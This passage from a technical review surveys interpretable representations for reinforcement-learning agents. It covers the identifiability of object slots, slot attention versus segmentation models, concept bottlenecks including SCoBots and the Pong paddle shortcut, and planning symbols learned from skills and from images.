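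The argument is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose the images differ only in position $a$ and brightness $b$, which are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Now mix them:

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Like $a$ and $b$, the new numbers $u$ and $v$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. A decoder that first converts them back into $a$ and $b$ will draw the same images with the same frequencies. So no learner can identify the true pair from images alone, even though changing $u$ alone changes both position and brightness. The theorem extends this to any smooth enough distribution of independent factors, each of which has infinitely many such mixtures.

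The same paper reports on more than 12,000 models trained with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. They also found no sign that better disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn a later task.

The goal may still be achievable, because real images have structure that a method can exploit. Slot attention builds in a lot of this structure by giving all slots the same format and having the decoder draw each one separately. But are such assumptions enough to guarantee that slots match objects?

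### When a proof is possible

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave the first positive answer in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They treat an image as the output of an unknown drawing function $f$, whose inputs are the true descriptions of the objects, and make two assumptions about $f$.

It must be *compositional*: each pixel depends on at most one object. It must also be *irreducible*, which means that an object can't be cut into two parts with separate information. To measure information, they use the rank of the matrix of derivatives $J$, roughly the number of independent ways in which a group of pixels can change. For every way of cutting an object's pixels into two groups $S$ and $S'$, they require

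$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S \cup S'} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S'}$$

If a submarine can only move horizontally and vertically, its front half can change in two ways, and so can its back half. Because the halves move together, the whole submarine also changes in only two ways. This is less than the sum for its halves, 2 + 2, so the submarine counts as one object. A submarine and a shark that move independently can change in four ways between them, which equals the sum of two for each, so they count as two objects.

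If the scenes meet both conditions, the theorem applies to any model that reconstructs them perfectly, uses exactly as many numbers as the scenes need, and has a compositional decoder. Each slot of such a model holds exactly one object.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one slot, with room for two numbers, covered pixels of both the submarine and the shark. Splitting either object takes extra numbers, so the slot can't store all the information needed for those pixels without leaving too little room for the rest of the scene. Some of that information must therefore be in another slot, which means some pixel depends on two slots, and the compositional decoder doesn't allow that.

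The theorem only guarantees separation between objects. Inside the submarine's slot, horizontal and vertical position may still be mixed, just as $u$ and $v$ mixed position and brightness.

To check how close a trained decoder comes to being compositional, Brady and colleagues add up, over all pixels $n$ and all pairs of slots, how strongly the pixel reacts to both:

$$C = \sum_n \sum_{k<j} \left\| \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\| \left\| \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\|$$

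$C$ is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. Among 180 small models trained on artificial data, those with both low $C$ and low reconstruction error tended to have slots that matched the true objects, as the theory predicts.

Real scenes violate the conditions because one pixel can depend on two objects, as happens with reflections, translucent surfaces, and borders where one object covers another. The models violate them too. When Brady and colleagues tested slot attention and two other methods on images of simple shapes, each object had five properties but each slot had sixteen numbers, and the slots used the extra capacity to store information about other objects. The decoder presumably ignored this information, so the masks could still look clean.

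This is a serious problem for an interpretable agent because its policy takes the slot as input, not the mask, and could use information that the decoder does not use. A rule that seems to depend on the diver might actually depend on a shark.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) loosen the first condition by allowing objects to share pixels. They assume that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do, and illustrate the idea with a cylinder reflected in a nearby cube. They point out that earlier results covered only trivial cases, such as objects that don't occlude each other. Their theorem goes up to what they call second-order interactions, and their experiments use only flat sprites and CLEVR6.

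Those experiments also show that a model can produce good masks even when its slots are mixed. On CLEVR6, slot attention grouped pixels about as well with a flexible transformer decoder as with the original decoder (95.4% against 97.0%). But on a second score, which drops when pixels depend on several slots at once, it got 63.1% with the transformer decoder and 95.3% with the original.

### Photographs, and the case for segmentation

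On textured images, a loss that counts every pixel can reward a model more for copying a patterned carpet than for finding the cup on it. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still describe slot methods as overly sensitive to low-level features. The main remedy is to reconstruct something other than pixels. According to *QASA* (2026), the slots in a method called DINOSAUR reproduce the features of a large pre-trained network, which scales better to real images. The objects the model finds then depend on what the pre-trained network has learned to distinguish.

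If a pre-trained network is allowed, it could be one that already outlines objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares slot methods with two *segmentation models*, networks trained on images whose objects are already outlined. The test scenes are computer-generated but use scans of real objects, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. In the table, grouping is the Rand index from before, and overlap measures how well the masks fit the objects.

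| | MOVi-C grouping | MOVi-C overlap | MOVi-E grouping | MOVi-E overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Neither segmentation model was trained on these datasets. HQES was trained on only 151,000 images, compared with 11 million for SAM. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that pre-trained segmentation can largely solve the problem of splitting a scene into objects, and they see no reason to insist on learning without labels. The results in the table support their conclusion as far as finding the outlines of objects is concerned.

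Their evidence that the outlines are useful is weaker. They cut out each object, replaced the rest of the picture with grey, and had an image classifier name what was left. On Waterbirds, a dataset where backgrounds mislead classifiers, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. But the paper acknowledges that the 96.0% figure depends on using the correct answer to help choose the cut-out. When the system had to choose which object mattered by itself, it reached 86.8%. On another dataset, ImageNet-9, it scored 88.6%, lower than the 91.9% of the classifier without cut-outs.

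*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026), which defends slots, objects that SAM produces masks without any vector describing what is inside them, and that it needs different settings for each image. The first objection no longer holds for newer models. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) points out that SAM2, SAM's successor, stores a compact vector for each object it follows through a video. It's also easy to crop an object and run any image encoder on the crop, as Rubinstein and colleagues did.

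Objects that appear later are harder to find. In a test with several views of a scene, *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) found that SAM2 drew sharper masks than the paper's slot-based method but missed objects absent from the first view, unless a person prompted it again. Enemies in *Seaquest* keep entering from the edges, so an agent that relied on such a tracker would need a separate routine to detect new ones.

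Slots still have the advantage of being compact. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, agree that outlining objects is a poor test of what slots are for. They fed slots to a language model and asked it questions about photographs. The model answered 57.8% of the questions in one benchmark correctly when given 196 feature vectors per image from the pre-trained network DINOv2, 53.2% when given seven slots built on the same network, and 38.2% when given random noise in place of the image. The seven slots therefore preserved about three quarters of the improvement over noise. But Singh and colleagues warn that a correct answer may come from the wrong slot, or from an object spread over several slots. They propose a score that gives credit only if the slots that most influenced the answer also cover the right objects.

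### Slots inside an agent

Evidence for the claimed benefits of slots in reinforcement learning is thin. Rubinstein and colleagues credit several papers with testing object-centric methods on control tasks, but still see a consistent lack of evidence that these methods let a system learn from fewer examples. A fair test would train the same agent twice, once on slots and once on an ordinary image encoder pre-trained on the same frames. Finding objects more accurately may not be enough, because the transformer that Derstroff and colleagues trained on exact object positions scored below the pixel agent until they changed the coordinates.

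An agent also has to keep track of objects over time. Slot attention has no memory of its own, and because its slots start at random, the submarine could be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. Video versions usually deal with this by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots. This works while an object is visible, but tracking becomes difficult when something covers it.

*Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) includes a test on 53 synthetic videos in which an object disappears completely and then returns. SlotContrast, an earlier method, scored 47.4 on grouping pixels consistently across the whole video. The new method, which stores an object's identity separately from its appearance, scored 71.3. A third method without that separation scored 69.1, so most of the gain doesn't depend on separating the two. Another system, *iSEE* (2026), learns without labels to return objects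 to their slots after long occlusions, and with a static camera it performs almost as well as a tracker trained on labelled boxes. But while an object is hidden, its slot can switch to a similar-looking object. Games often have many identical enemies, so this failure could be common there.

Persistent slots matter most for *world models*, which predict the result of an action so that an agent can compare plans before acting. An object-based world model predicts the next state of each slot instead of the next image. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) combines such a model with a search over possible action sequences. Shindo and colleagues describe recent world models for Atari that start from pre-trained segmentation, but the researchers still call extracting objects from raw Atari frames a fundamental challenge.

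The most readable design of this kind is in *SCOUT* (2026), a world model for planning when some objects are out of sight. Each of its slots contains a centre in three-dimensional space, a size, and a probability that the object exists:

$$s_i = (\mu_i, \sigma_i, p_i), \qquad \mu_i, \sigma_i \in \mathbb{R}^3, \quad p_i \in [0,1]$$

A segmentation model proposes the visible objects, and additional slots represent objects that may be hidden. Fixed geometric formulas then compute the relations between slots. Because the designers decided in advance what each number means, an engineer can read the system's estimates of where a hidden cup is and how likely it is to be there. In slot attention, the numbers get their meaning during training instead.

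### A separate slot is not a named object

Slot attention can separate the objects in an image perfectly and still produce a list whose entries are unreadable. A slot may represent only the shark, but it does so with, say, 128 numbers, none of which means "shark" or "moving left". The slot's index doesn't identify the object either, because swapping the slots' starting values swaps their contents. A rule such as "if slot 3 is close, fire" could therefore refer to a different object each time.

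Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, call the raw slots "uninterpretable" and use a small number of labels to name them. They convert each slot into a vector with separate blocks for concepts such as colour and shape. A small classifier reads each block and picks the most probable value, producing facts like `color(obj1, red)` that a logic program can use. Because the order of the slots is arbitrary, an algorithm first pairs them with the labelled objects in each training image.

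Tiwari and colleagues needed labels for between 1% and 15% of the training images. In CLEVR, which has 70,000 training images, 1% is 700. They report that a separate logic program using these facts performs almost as well as systems trained as a whole. But CLEVR has only a few shapes, colours, sizes and materials, and a person had to choose those categories.

Segmentation models can also take an object's name as input. *SAM 3* (2025) outlines the objects that match a given concept, so a user could ask for "shark" and get masks that already have that label. Its developers at Meta recommend further training for unusual domains, which may well include the blocky sprites of an Atari game. On video, the computation needed grows with the number of objects the model follows. With either method, people supply the vocabulary. In `color(obj1, red)`, the labels tie `red` to a colour that people recognise,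 while `obj1` only refers to whichever slot captured the object in this image.

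## How does a concept bottleneck show what an agent relies on?

Even when a system produces readable facts such as `color(obj1, red)`, its decision may depend on something else in the image. A *concept bottleneck* prevents this by making the system predict a list of human-chosen concepts, then compute its output from that list alone. Researchers were already using the idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook it in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to it with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, testing it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds.

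### From image to concepts to output

The model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns the input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each concept. The second, $f$, turns those numbers into the output:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For the x-rays, the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output is a grade for the severity of arthritis. Every training example needs an input $x$, the true concept values $c$ and the correct output $y$, but the trained model takes only $x$ as input.

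A network could also learn to predict concepts as a side task, with one branch for the concepts and another for the output. That isn't a bottleneck, because editing a predicted concept would leave the output unchanged.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. $L_C$ measures the error in the concepts, $L_Y$ measures the error in the output, and each sum is over the training examples.

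- *Independent* training fits each part by itself, and $f$ learns from the true concepts: $\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c)$ and $\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$.
- *Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts, including its mistakes: $\min_f \sum L_Y(f(\hat{c}), y)$.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once: $\min_{f,g} \sum \big[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c) \big]$.

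$\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. At zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer isn't trained to match named concepts. With a very large $\lambda$, joint training behaves like sequential training.

| Model | X-ray grade, typical error (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
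| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but reduced it by a few percentage points on the birds, where the model had to tell 200 species apart using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck model was wrong about the attributes 3% of the time, compared with about 9% for a simple linear model trained to recover them from the ordinary network's internal values.

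In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute like "black wings", so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and the bottleneck was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts wouldn't necessarily give this protection.

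### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck also lets a person change the value of one concept and see how the output changes. In a made-up example, $f$ computes the grade as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.8 × spurs. The model predicts 2.0 for narrowing and 0.5 for spurs, so the grade is 1.4. If a radiologist sees a large spur and sets that value to 2.0, the grade becomes 2.6. She can see from this how much the model relies on spurs, but not whether spurs cause arthritis, because she has only edited a number in the model.

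Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, presumably because its second part had learned from true values.

Corrections can also do harm. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to only 0.01 on the x-rays, the joint model's concepts drifted away from their labels, and copying in the true values slightly increased its error. The second part had learned to use whatever the first part sent it, which no longer matched the names. (This is related to *leakage*, where a concept's value carries more information than its name suggests.)

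For the birds, it was less clear what number to use for a correction. In the sequential and joint models, the second part takes raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no particular number means "true". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false". A joint model that used probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but using probabilities raised the error rate without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

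The bird results are also optimistic because of how the researchers corrected attributes. To clean up noisy labels, they had given all birds of a species the same attributes. They corrected only attributes visible in the photograph, but they used the species' values, which can differ from those of the individual bird. They also assumed that the person making corrections never makes a mistake. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes a test without that assumption, on a decision-support task about robots. One ordinary bottleneck model started at 84.5% accuracy. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised this to 91.8% with perfect corrections and 88.6% with an expert's, but lowered it to 83.9% with a language model's. When the expert corrected every uncertain concept, accuracy was 86.0%, lower than when the expert corrected at most one.

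Most work on concept bottlenecks still concerns image classification. According to Tiwari and colleagues, traditional bottlenecks describe the image as a whole and need labels for every concept, while newer ones need fewer labels or attach concepts to individual objects. An agent's decisions often depend on how objects are placed relative to each other, so its bottleneck also needs concepts for these spatial relations.

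### Objects, relations and actions

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) brought relations into the bottleneck in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, split the policy into stages:

$$s_t \;\to\; \Omega_t \;\to\; \Gamma_t \;\to\; a_t$$

1. An object detector turns the screen $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. Each entry gives the object's type, its current and previous positions, its size, its colour and, where available, its orientation.
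2. Hand-written functions turn the list into relations $\Gamma_t$, such as the vertical distance between two objects, or an object's speed.
3. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning to choose the action $a_t$ from these values.
4. After training, a rule-extraction method rewrites the network as a decision tree. (How faithful such rewriting is matters for any explanation that relies on it.)

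In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Suppose, again with invented positions, that the agent's paddle is at 100, the ball at 130 and the opponent's paddle at 128, measured down from the top of the screen. The second stage computes the vertical distance from the agent's paddle as 30 to the ball and 28 to the opponent's paddle. The tree might contain the test "ball more than 10 below the paddle?", with "move down" on the yes branch. A reader can follow the decision from the positions to the joystick movement.

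The SCoBots experiments used OCAtari's object lists instead of a learned detector, and computed the relations with fixed formulas. Only the third stage learned from play, so training couldn't encode extra information in the concepts. The experiments therefore isolate what a bottleneck reveals about a decision, but they don't test perception.

The list of concepts also has to cover what the agent needs to play the game. Delfosse and colleagues say that *Ms. Pac-Man* might need further information about the maze, and they didn't test SCoBots on it. A side channel can make up for a missing concept by carrying unnamed information past the bottleneck. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier multi-agent system by Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) in which this channel is optional. SCoBots leave it out to keep their decisions understandable. Koh and colleagues explain that with a side channel,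 someone who edits a concept can't be sure of the effect, because the channel may carry the same concept.

### The opponent's paddle in *Pong*

All the trained agents in the study seemed to play *Pong* well. A match goes to 21 points and the score is the difference between the two sides, so it runs from −21 to 21. The SCoBot scored 17.2 on average, and an agent that learned from pixels scored 16.4. The human reference is 14.6, and random play gets −20.7. (In an older setup without randomly repeated actions, the pixel agent scored 20.9.)

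In Delfosse and colleagues' example, the decision tree showed that the SCoBot chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and at least partly ignored the ball. They found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%, so the agent could estimate the ball's height from the opponent's position. The researchers suggest that the opponent's position may have been the more reliable signal, since the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

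To check this, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The ball was still visible, so an agent that tracked it should still have played well. The SCoBot, the pixel agent, and an agent trained with DQN (another reinforcement learning algorithm) all fell to about the level of random play.

They then removed the opponent from the object list and trained a new SCoBot. This agent could not use the opponent's position, and it played both versions of the game successfully.

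| Agent | Ordinary *Pong* | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its list | 17.5 | Still plays well |

The new agent also lost some other inputs, such as colours, so the two SCoBots differ in more than one way. But the result shows that an agent can play the game without seeing the opponent. Its scores in ordinary *Pong* show no sign that it plays worse, even though it can't aim away from the other paddle.

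A bottleneck does not protect against a misleading concept that people have included in it. The SCoBot still learned to follow the opponent, as the pixel agent apparently did, because doing so wins points in ordinary *Pong*. In the bird experiment, the bottleneck made the misleading background harder to use because the background wasn't on the list of concepts. The opponent's paddle was on the list, so the SCoBot could use it like any other concept.

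The concept bottleneck made the fault much easier to find. The fault did not show in the score, and saliency maps for the pixel agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. The tree used a particular distance, which suggested testing the agent with the opponent hidden. Anyone could have run the same test on the pixel agent, but they would first have needed a reason to try it. The result is also harder to interpret for the pixel agent, which may have failed partly because it had never seen a screen with a missing paddle.

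The repair was also simpler than it would have been for a pixel agent. The researchers deleted one entry from a list and retrained the agent. A person still had to read the tree, recognise that following the opponent was a bad strategy, and decide what to delete.

### Rewards made from concepts

The same named values can also go into the reward. Delfosse and colleagues let an expert add a weighted sum of relations to the game's own reward:

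$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_g\, g$$

Here each $\alpha_g$ sets how strongly the relation $g$ counts, and a negative value makes it a penalty. In *Pong*, an agent that plays at random takes about 2,200 steps to score its first point, because only shots from the edge of the paddle are likely to get past the opponent. When the researchers rewarded the agent for staying level with the ball, a beginner made a winning shot about every 820 steps. The resulting agent didn't depend on the opponent either, so this reward was a second way to fix the fault.

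In *Skiing*, the player has to pass between pairs of flags on the way down a slope. At first, the agent was rewarded only for approaching the flags, and it learned to stop between them. With an added reward for speed, the agent scored −6,530 on average, while a SCoBot trained without human guidance scored −23,004. Random play scores −17,098 and the human reference is −4,336, so the guided agent's human-normalised score is about 0.83. The concept names made the rewards easy to write, but they didn't ensure that the rewards would produce the intended behaviour.

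### Who supplies the labels?

OCAtari provides the concepts for an Atari game with almost no work per frame, but people have to label the concepts in real images. Koh and colleagues' x-ray dataset has 36,369 examples with ten concepts each, so radiologists supplied more than 360,000 values. A bottleneck can reduce the number of images needed, since the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the x-rays. But each x-ray needs eleven labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is still about 2.75 times as high. The trade makes sense when a new x-ray is expensive and a doctor will examine each one anyway.

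Agents make labelling harder because their behaviour determines what they see. An agent early in its training on *Seaquest* may never have six divers on board, so labels collected then would contain no examples of that concept. Somebody would have to label more frames as the agent improves.

Labelling only a few examples can reduce the labelling work. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on simple images, using slots to find the objects. On CLEVR-Hans3, which has 9,000 training scenes with deliberately misleading patterns, their system classified 97.0% of test scenes correctly when 5% of the training scenes had concept labels. With 1%, or 90 scenes, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points between runs. Average accuracy across concepts can also hide poor accuracy on one of them. On the larger CLEVR dataset with 1% of the labels, the version with the stronger image encoder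 got an object's size right 94.4% of the time but its colour only 36.7% of the time, so a rule that tests `color(obj1, red)` would be readable but usually wrong.

*Vision-language models*, which process images and text together, can replace some of the human labelling. LICORICE, a method for concept-based agents, aims to reduce the number of labels people must provide and can get labels from a vision-language model instead. In image classification, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses a minimal number of human annotations to refine bottlenecks guided by a vision-language model.

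The labels from these models contain mistakes, and an agent that takes them as input inherits those mistakes. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *CDE*, short for Concept-Driven Exploration, which trains a robot arm from the images of a camera on its wrist. A language model first reads the task, such as "Open the microwave door", and names the object that matters, here the door handle. A vision-language system then outlines the handle in the camera images. The robot's network turns each image into an internal vector from which it must redraw the outline, and the error $L_{\text{outline}}$ in the redrawing becomes a bonus reward:

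$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} + w \cdot \min(L_{\text{outline}}, 1)$$

The weight $w$ sets the size of the bonus. The error is usually larger for unfamiliar views, so the bonus encourages the robot to look at the handle from new positions. The bonus shrinks as the network improves. After training, the robot no longer needs the vision-language system.

With outlines from that system, Mao and colleagues' method outperformed all the alternatives on four of five simulated tasks. One alternative gave the outline directly to the policy, which made it more vulnerable to errors in the outline. On a real robot arm, Mao and colleagues' method succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task.

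However, this robustness comes from loosening the bottleneck. A person can look at the redrawn outline to see whether the network has located the handle, but the policy takes the internal vector as its input. The outline affects the policy only through whether it contains more than a small number of pixels, for example 20. The system uses this threshold to decide whether the handle is in view, and switches between two vectors accordingly. Erasing the outline could therefore change what the robot does, but moving it to the wrong side of the image would not.

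## How can an agent form its own symbols for planning?

People chose every concept in the concept bottlenecks above, so an agent couldn't use a distinction they had left out. To plan, an agent needs symbols only for the distinctions that determine whether a sequence of actions will work, and it may be able to find those distinctions itself by trying out its actions.

A classical planning program uses *propositions*, which are statements that are either true or false, and a description of each action. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, give the example of `OpenDoor`, whose preconditions are `DoorUnlocked` and `DoorClosed` and whose effect is to make `DoorClosed` false. People usually write these descriptions by hand, in a language called PDDL. But a robot's camera produces pixels, which don't determine where "closed" ends and "open" begins, or whether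 the distinction matters. Konidaris and colleagues derive the distinctions from the skills the robot already has.

### Where a skill can start and where it leads

Each skill is an option, so it has a starting and a stopping condition. A symbol, in their definition, is the name of a test that the robot can run on its current state, and so also of the set of states that pass the test. Two kinds of set matter for planning. The *precondition* of a skill $o$ names $I_o$, the set of states in which the skill can start. The *image* is the set of states in which the robot could end up if it runs $o$ from somewhere in a set $X$:

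$$\mathrm{Im}(X, o) = \{\, s' \mid P(s' \mid s, o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in X \,\}$$

To check a plan $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n$ from a set of possible starting states $Z_0$, the robot computes $Z_1 = \mathrm{Im}(Z_0, o_1)$, then $Z_2 = \mathrm{Im}(Z_1, o_2)$, and so on. The plan is certain to run to the end exactly when

$$Z_{j-1} \subseteq I_{o_j} \quad \text{for every step } j$$

The robot could get stuck if and only if some state in $Z_1$ lies outside $I_{o_2}$. Preconditions and images are therefore sufficient for judging plans of any length. They are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to accept and reject the same plans. Goals need no separate treatment, since a goal can count as a final skill that can start only in the goal states.

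Images can be too complicated to use, for example if a skill sends every starting state to a different end state. But many robot skills finish in the same small region wherever they begin. For these skills, one *effect set* per skill can replace the image, and the robot only has to check, for each pair of skills, whether the effect set of the first lies inside the starting set of the second. Ten skills need 100 such checks. The results form a graph of which skill can follow which, and a planner can search that graph without using the original states.

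Some skills must be split before the method can use them. "Walk through the door you are facing" ends in a different room for each door, so the method splits it into one skill per door. Other skills change only some of the variables that describe the world. For example, picking up a bottle moves the hand and the bottle but not the cupboard. For these skills, the method lists the variables that change and keeps the others at their previous values.

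### A plan of two skills

A strict yes-or-no check breaks down once the robot has to learn the sets from experience. One of the test environments is the playroom, a simulated room with a light switch, buttons, a bell and a toy monkey. A hand must be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the skill that moves the hand stops within exactly that distance. If the learned boundary of either set is slightly off, the check rejects a plan that would have worked. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the sets with probabilities. $Z_{j-1}$ becomes a distribution over the states the robot may be in before step $j$, and the chance that the next skill can start is

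$$e_j = \int P(s \in I_{o_j})\, Z_{j-1}(s)\, ds$$

The chance of getting through the whole plan is the product $e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to drive to a cupboard and then open it. In 5% of its possible starting positions a chair blocks the way and the first skill can't start, so $e_1$ is 0.95. The robot doesn't always stop in the same place:

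| Where the robot stops | Probability | Chance that it can open the cupboard from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the door | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Slightly to the left | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Too far left | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to $e_2$ = 0.84, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.84, or about 0.80. Long plans need much more reliable skills. A 42-step plan succeeds only 12% of the time if each step works 95% of the time, and 66% of the time if each step works 99% of the time.

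### From a monkey to a bottle

The researchers wrote the sets for the playroom by hand to show that the construction works. The room has 33 continuous measurements and 20 skills, and the method produced 20 symbols. Making the monkey cry out takes a plan of 13 skills, which includes turning on the music and then throwing a ball at the bell in the dark. An ordinary planner found the plan in 2.8 milliseconds, while a simple search over the sets themselves took 3.2 seconds.

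In the second environment, the Treasure Game, the agent learned the symbols itself. The player climbs ladders, flips handles that open doors, and fetches a key and then some treasure. The agent ran 4,000 randomly chosen skills and built 30 symbols and 345 rules from the results. The shortest plan for bringing the treasure home has 42 skills, or about 3,800 individual moves, and the planner computed its policy in under a fifth of a second. But the agent received nine numbers as input, including the positions of the player, key and treasure and the angles of the handles, so it did not have to start from pixels.

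The third test used a real two-armed robot called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It learned from 167 runs of its skills, which the researchers selected by hand for even coverage. Its input, compressed to 30 numbers, was depth images, its position in the room and its joint angles. It then planned each of two tasks in about 5 milliseconds.

The plans handled some awkward dependencies. A bright light in the cupboard blinds the camera, the open cupboard door blocks the light switch, and the robot can't open anything while holding the bottle. To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the cupboard, and then went back for the bottle. Nobody had written these constraints into the skills, but the skills were written by people, who also stuck printed markers on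 the handles and the bottle so that the robot could find them.

### What a person can read in `symbol11`

The robot's symbols have names like `symbol4` and `symbol11`. To find out what they meant, the researchers drew 200 samples of each one, averaged them into a picture, and interpreted it with a phrase such as "the cupboard is closed". Most of the pictures are clear enough to interpret this way. The planner doesn't use these interpretations, and shuffling the symbols' names would not change its plans.

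Reading the rules this way can expose errors. One rule, for driving from the cooler to the cupboard, includes a 4% chance that the trip flips the light switch. Konidaris and colleagues traced this mistake to a compression error in a single recorded run. An engineer could find and delete it quickly, which would be much harder if the error were in a neural network.

But the symbols are not always the ones a person would choose. The robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". Its rule for taking the bottle out of the cupboard tests that the gripper is empty and that the bottle is not in the cooler. This test is correct, and a separate symbol would be redundant, because the bottle can only be in the cupboard, the cooler or the gripper. A person reading the rule could easily miss this assumption. If someone took the bottle home, the robot would still try to get it from the cupboard.

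The Treasure Game has a similar problem. During training, every time the agent was near the top of the screen, it could climb down the ladder there, so it learned that it can climb down from any position that is high enough, including positions inside solid concrete. The error doesn't harm planning, because the agent never gets into the concrete, but it adds rules about impossible situations that a reader has to separate from the rest.

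### Different skills need different symbols

When an agent's skills change, its symbols have to change too. Konidaris and colleagues imagine two robots in the same room. One drives to the middle of a wall and needs symbols like `AtLeftWall`. The other follows the walls, stops at corners and doors, and needs symbols like `LowerLeftCorner`. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) uses this dependence to build a hierarchy. The agent learns skills, derives symbols from them, learns higher-level skills over those symbols, and repeats. Symbols become more abstract at higher levels, and a person who had learned to read one level's symbols would have to learn the next level's as well.

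*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied the construction to skills that a robot had discovered for itself. However, each symbol is tied to the task in which the agent learned it, and *Learning Portable Representations* calls this lack of generalisation a major shortcoming. Konidaris and colleagues had already pointed out that a robot in an office would have to learn to pick up each object separately in every location.

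Other researchers start from readable symbols and learn the skills. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), people supply predicates such as `HandEmpty(robot)` and `Grasped(robot, stick)`, and the robot learns from demonstrations how to get from a state where the first is true to one where the second is true. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns relational symbols and skills together from raw demonstrations, and claims to be the first to do so.

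### Latplan: planning with 200 unnamed bits

In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) object that the early version of the skills-to-symbols method began with skills that people had named and inputs that were already symbolic, such as distances to objects. Their system, Latplan, starts from pairs of unlabelled images. Each pair shows a puzzle before and after one legal move, with no label for the move.

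First, Latplan trains an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a short code and redraws the image from the code. The code has to consist of zeros and ones, because a planner can't work with values in between. Simply rounding the values would block the gradients, and the network that redraws the image would never have practised on exact zeros and ones. Latplan instead pushes the values towards 0 and 1 gradually during training. If $\pi_i$ is the network's probability for option $i$ (true or false), the value it passes on is

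$$z_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$, the temperature, falls towards zero. Without the noise, a bit that is 70% likely to be true has the value 0.7 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.9998 at $\tau = 0.1$.

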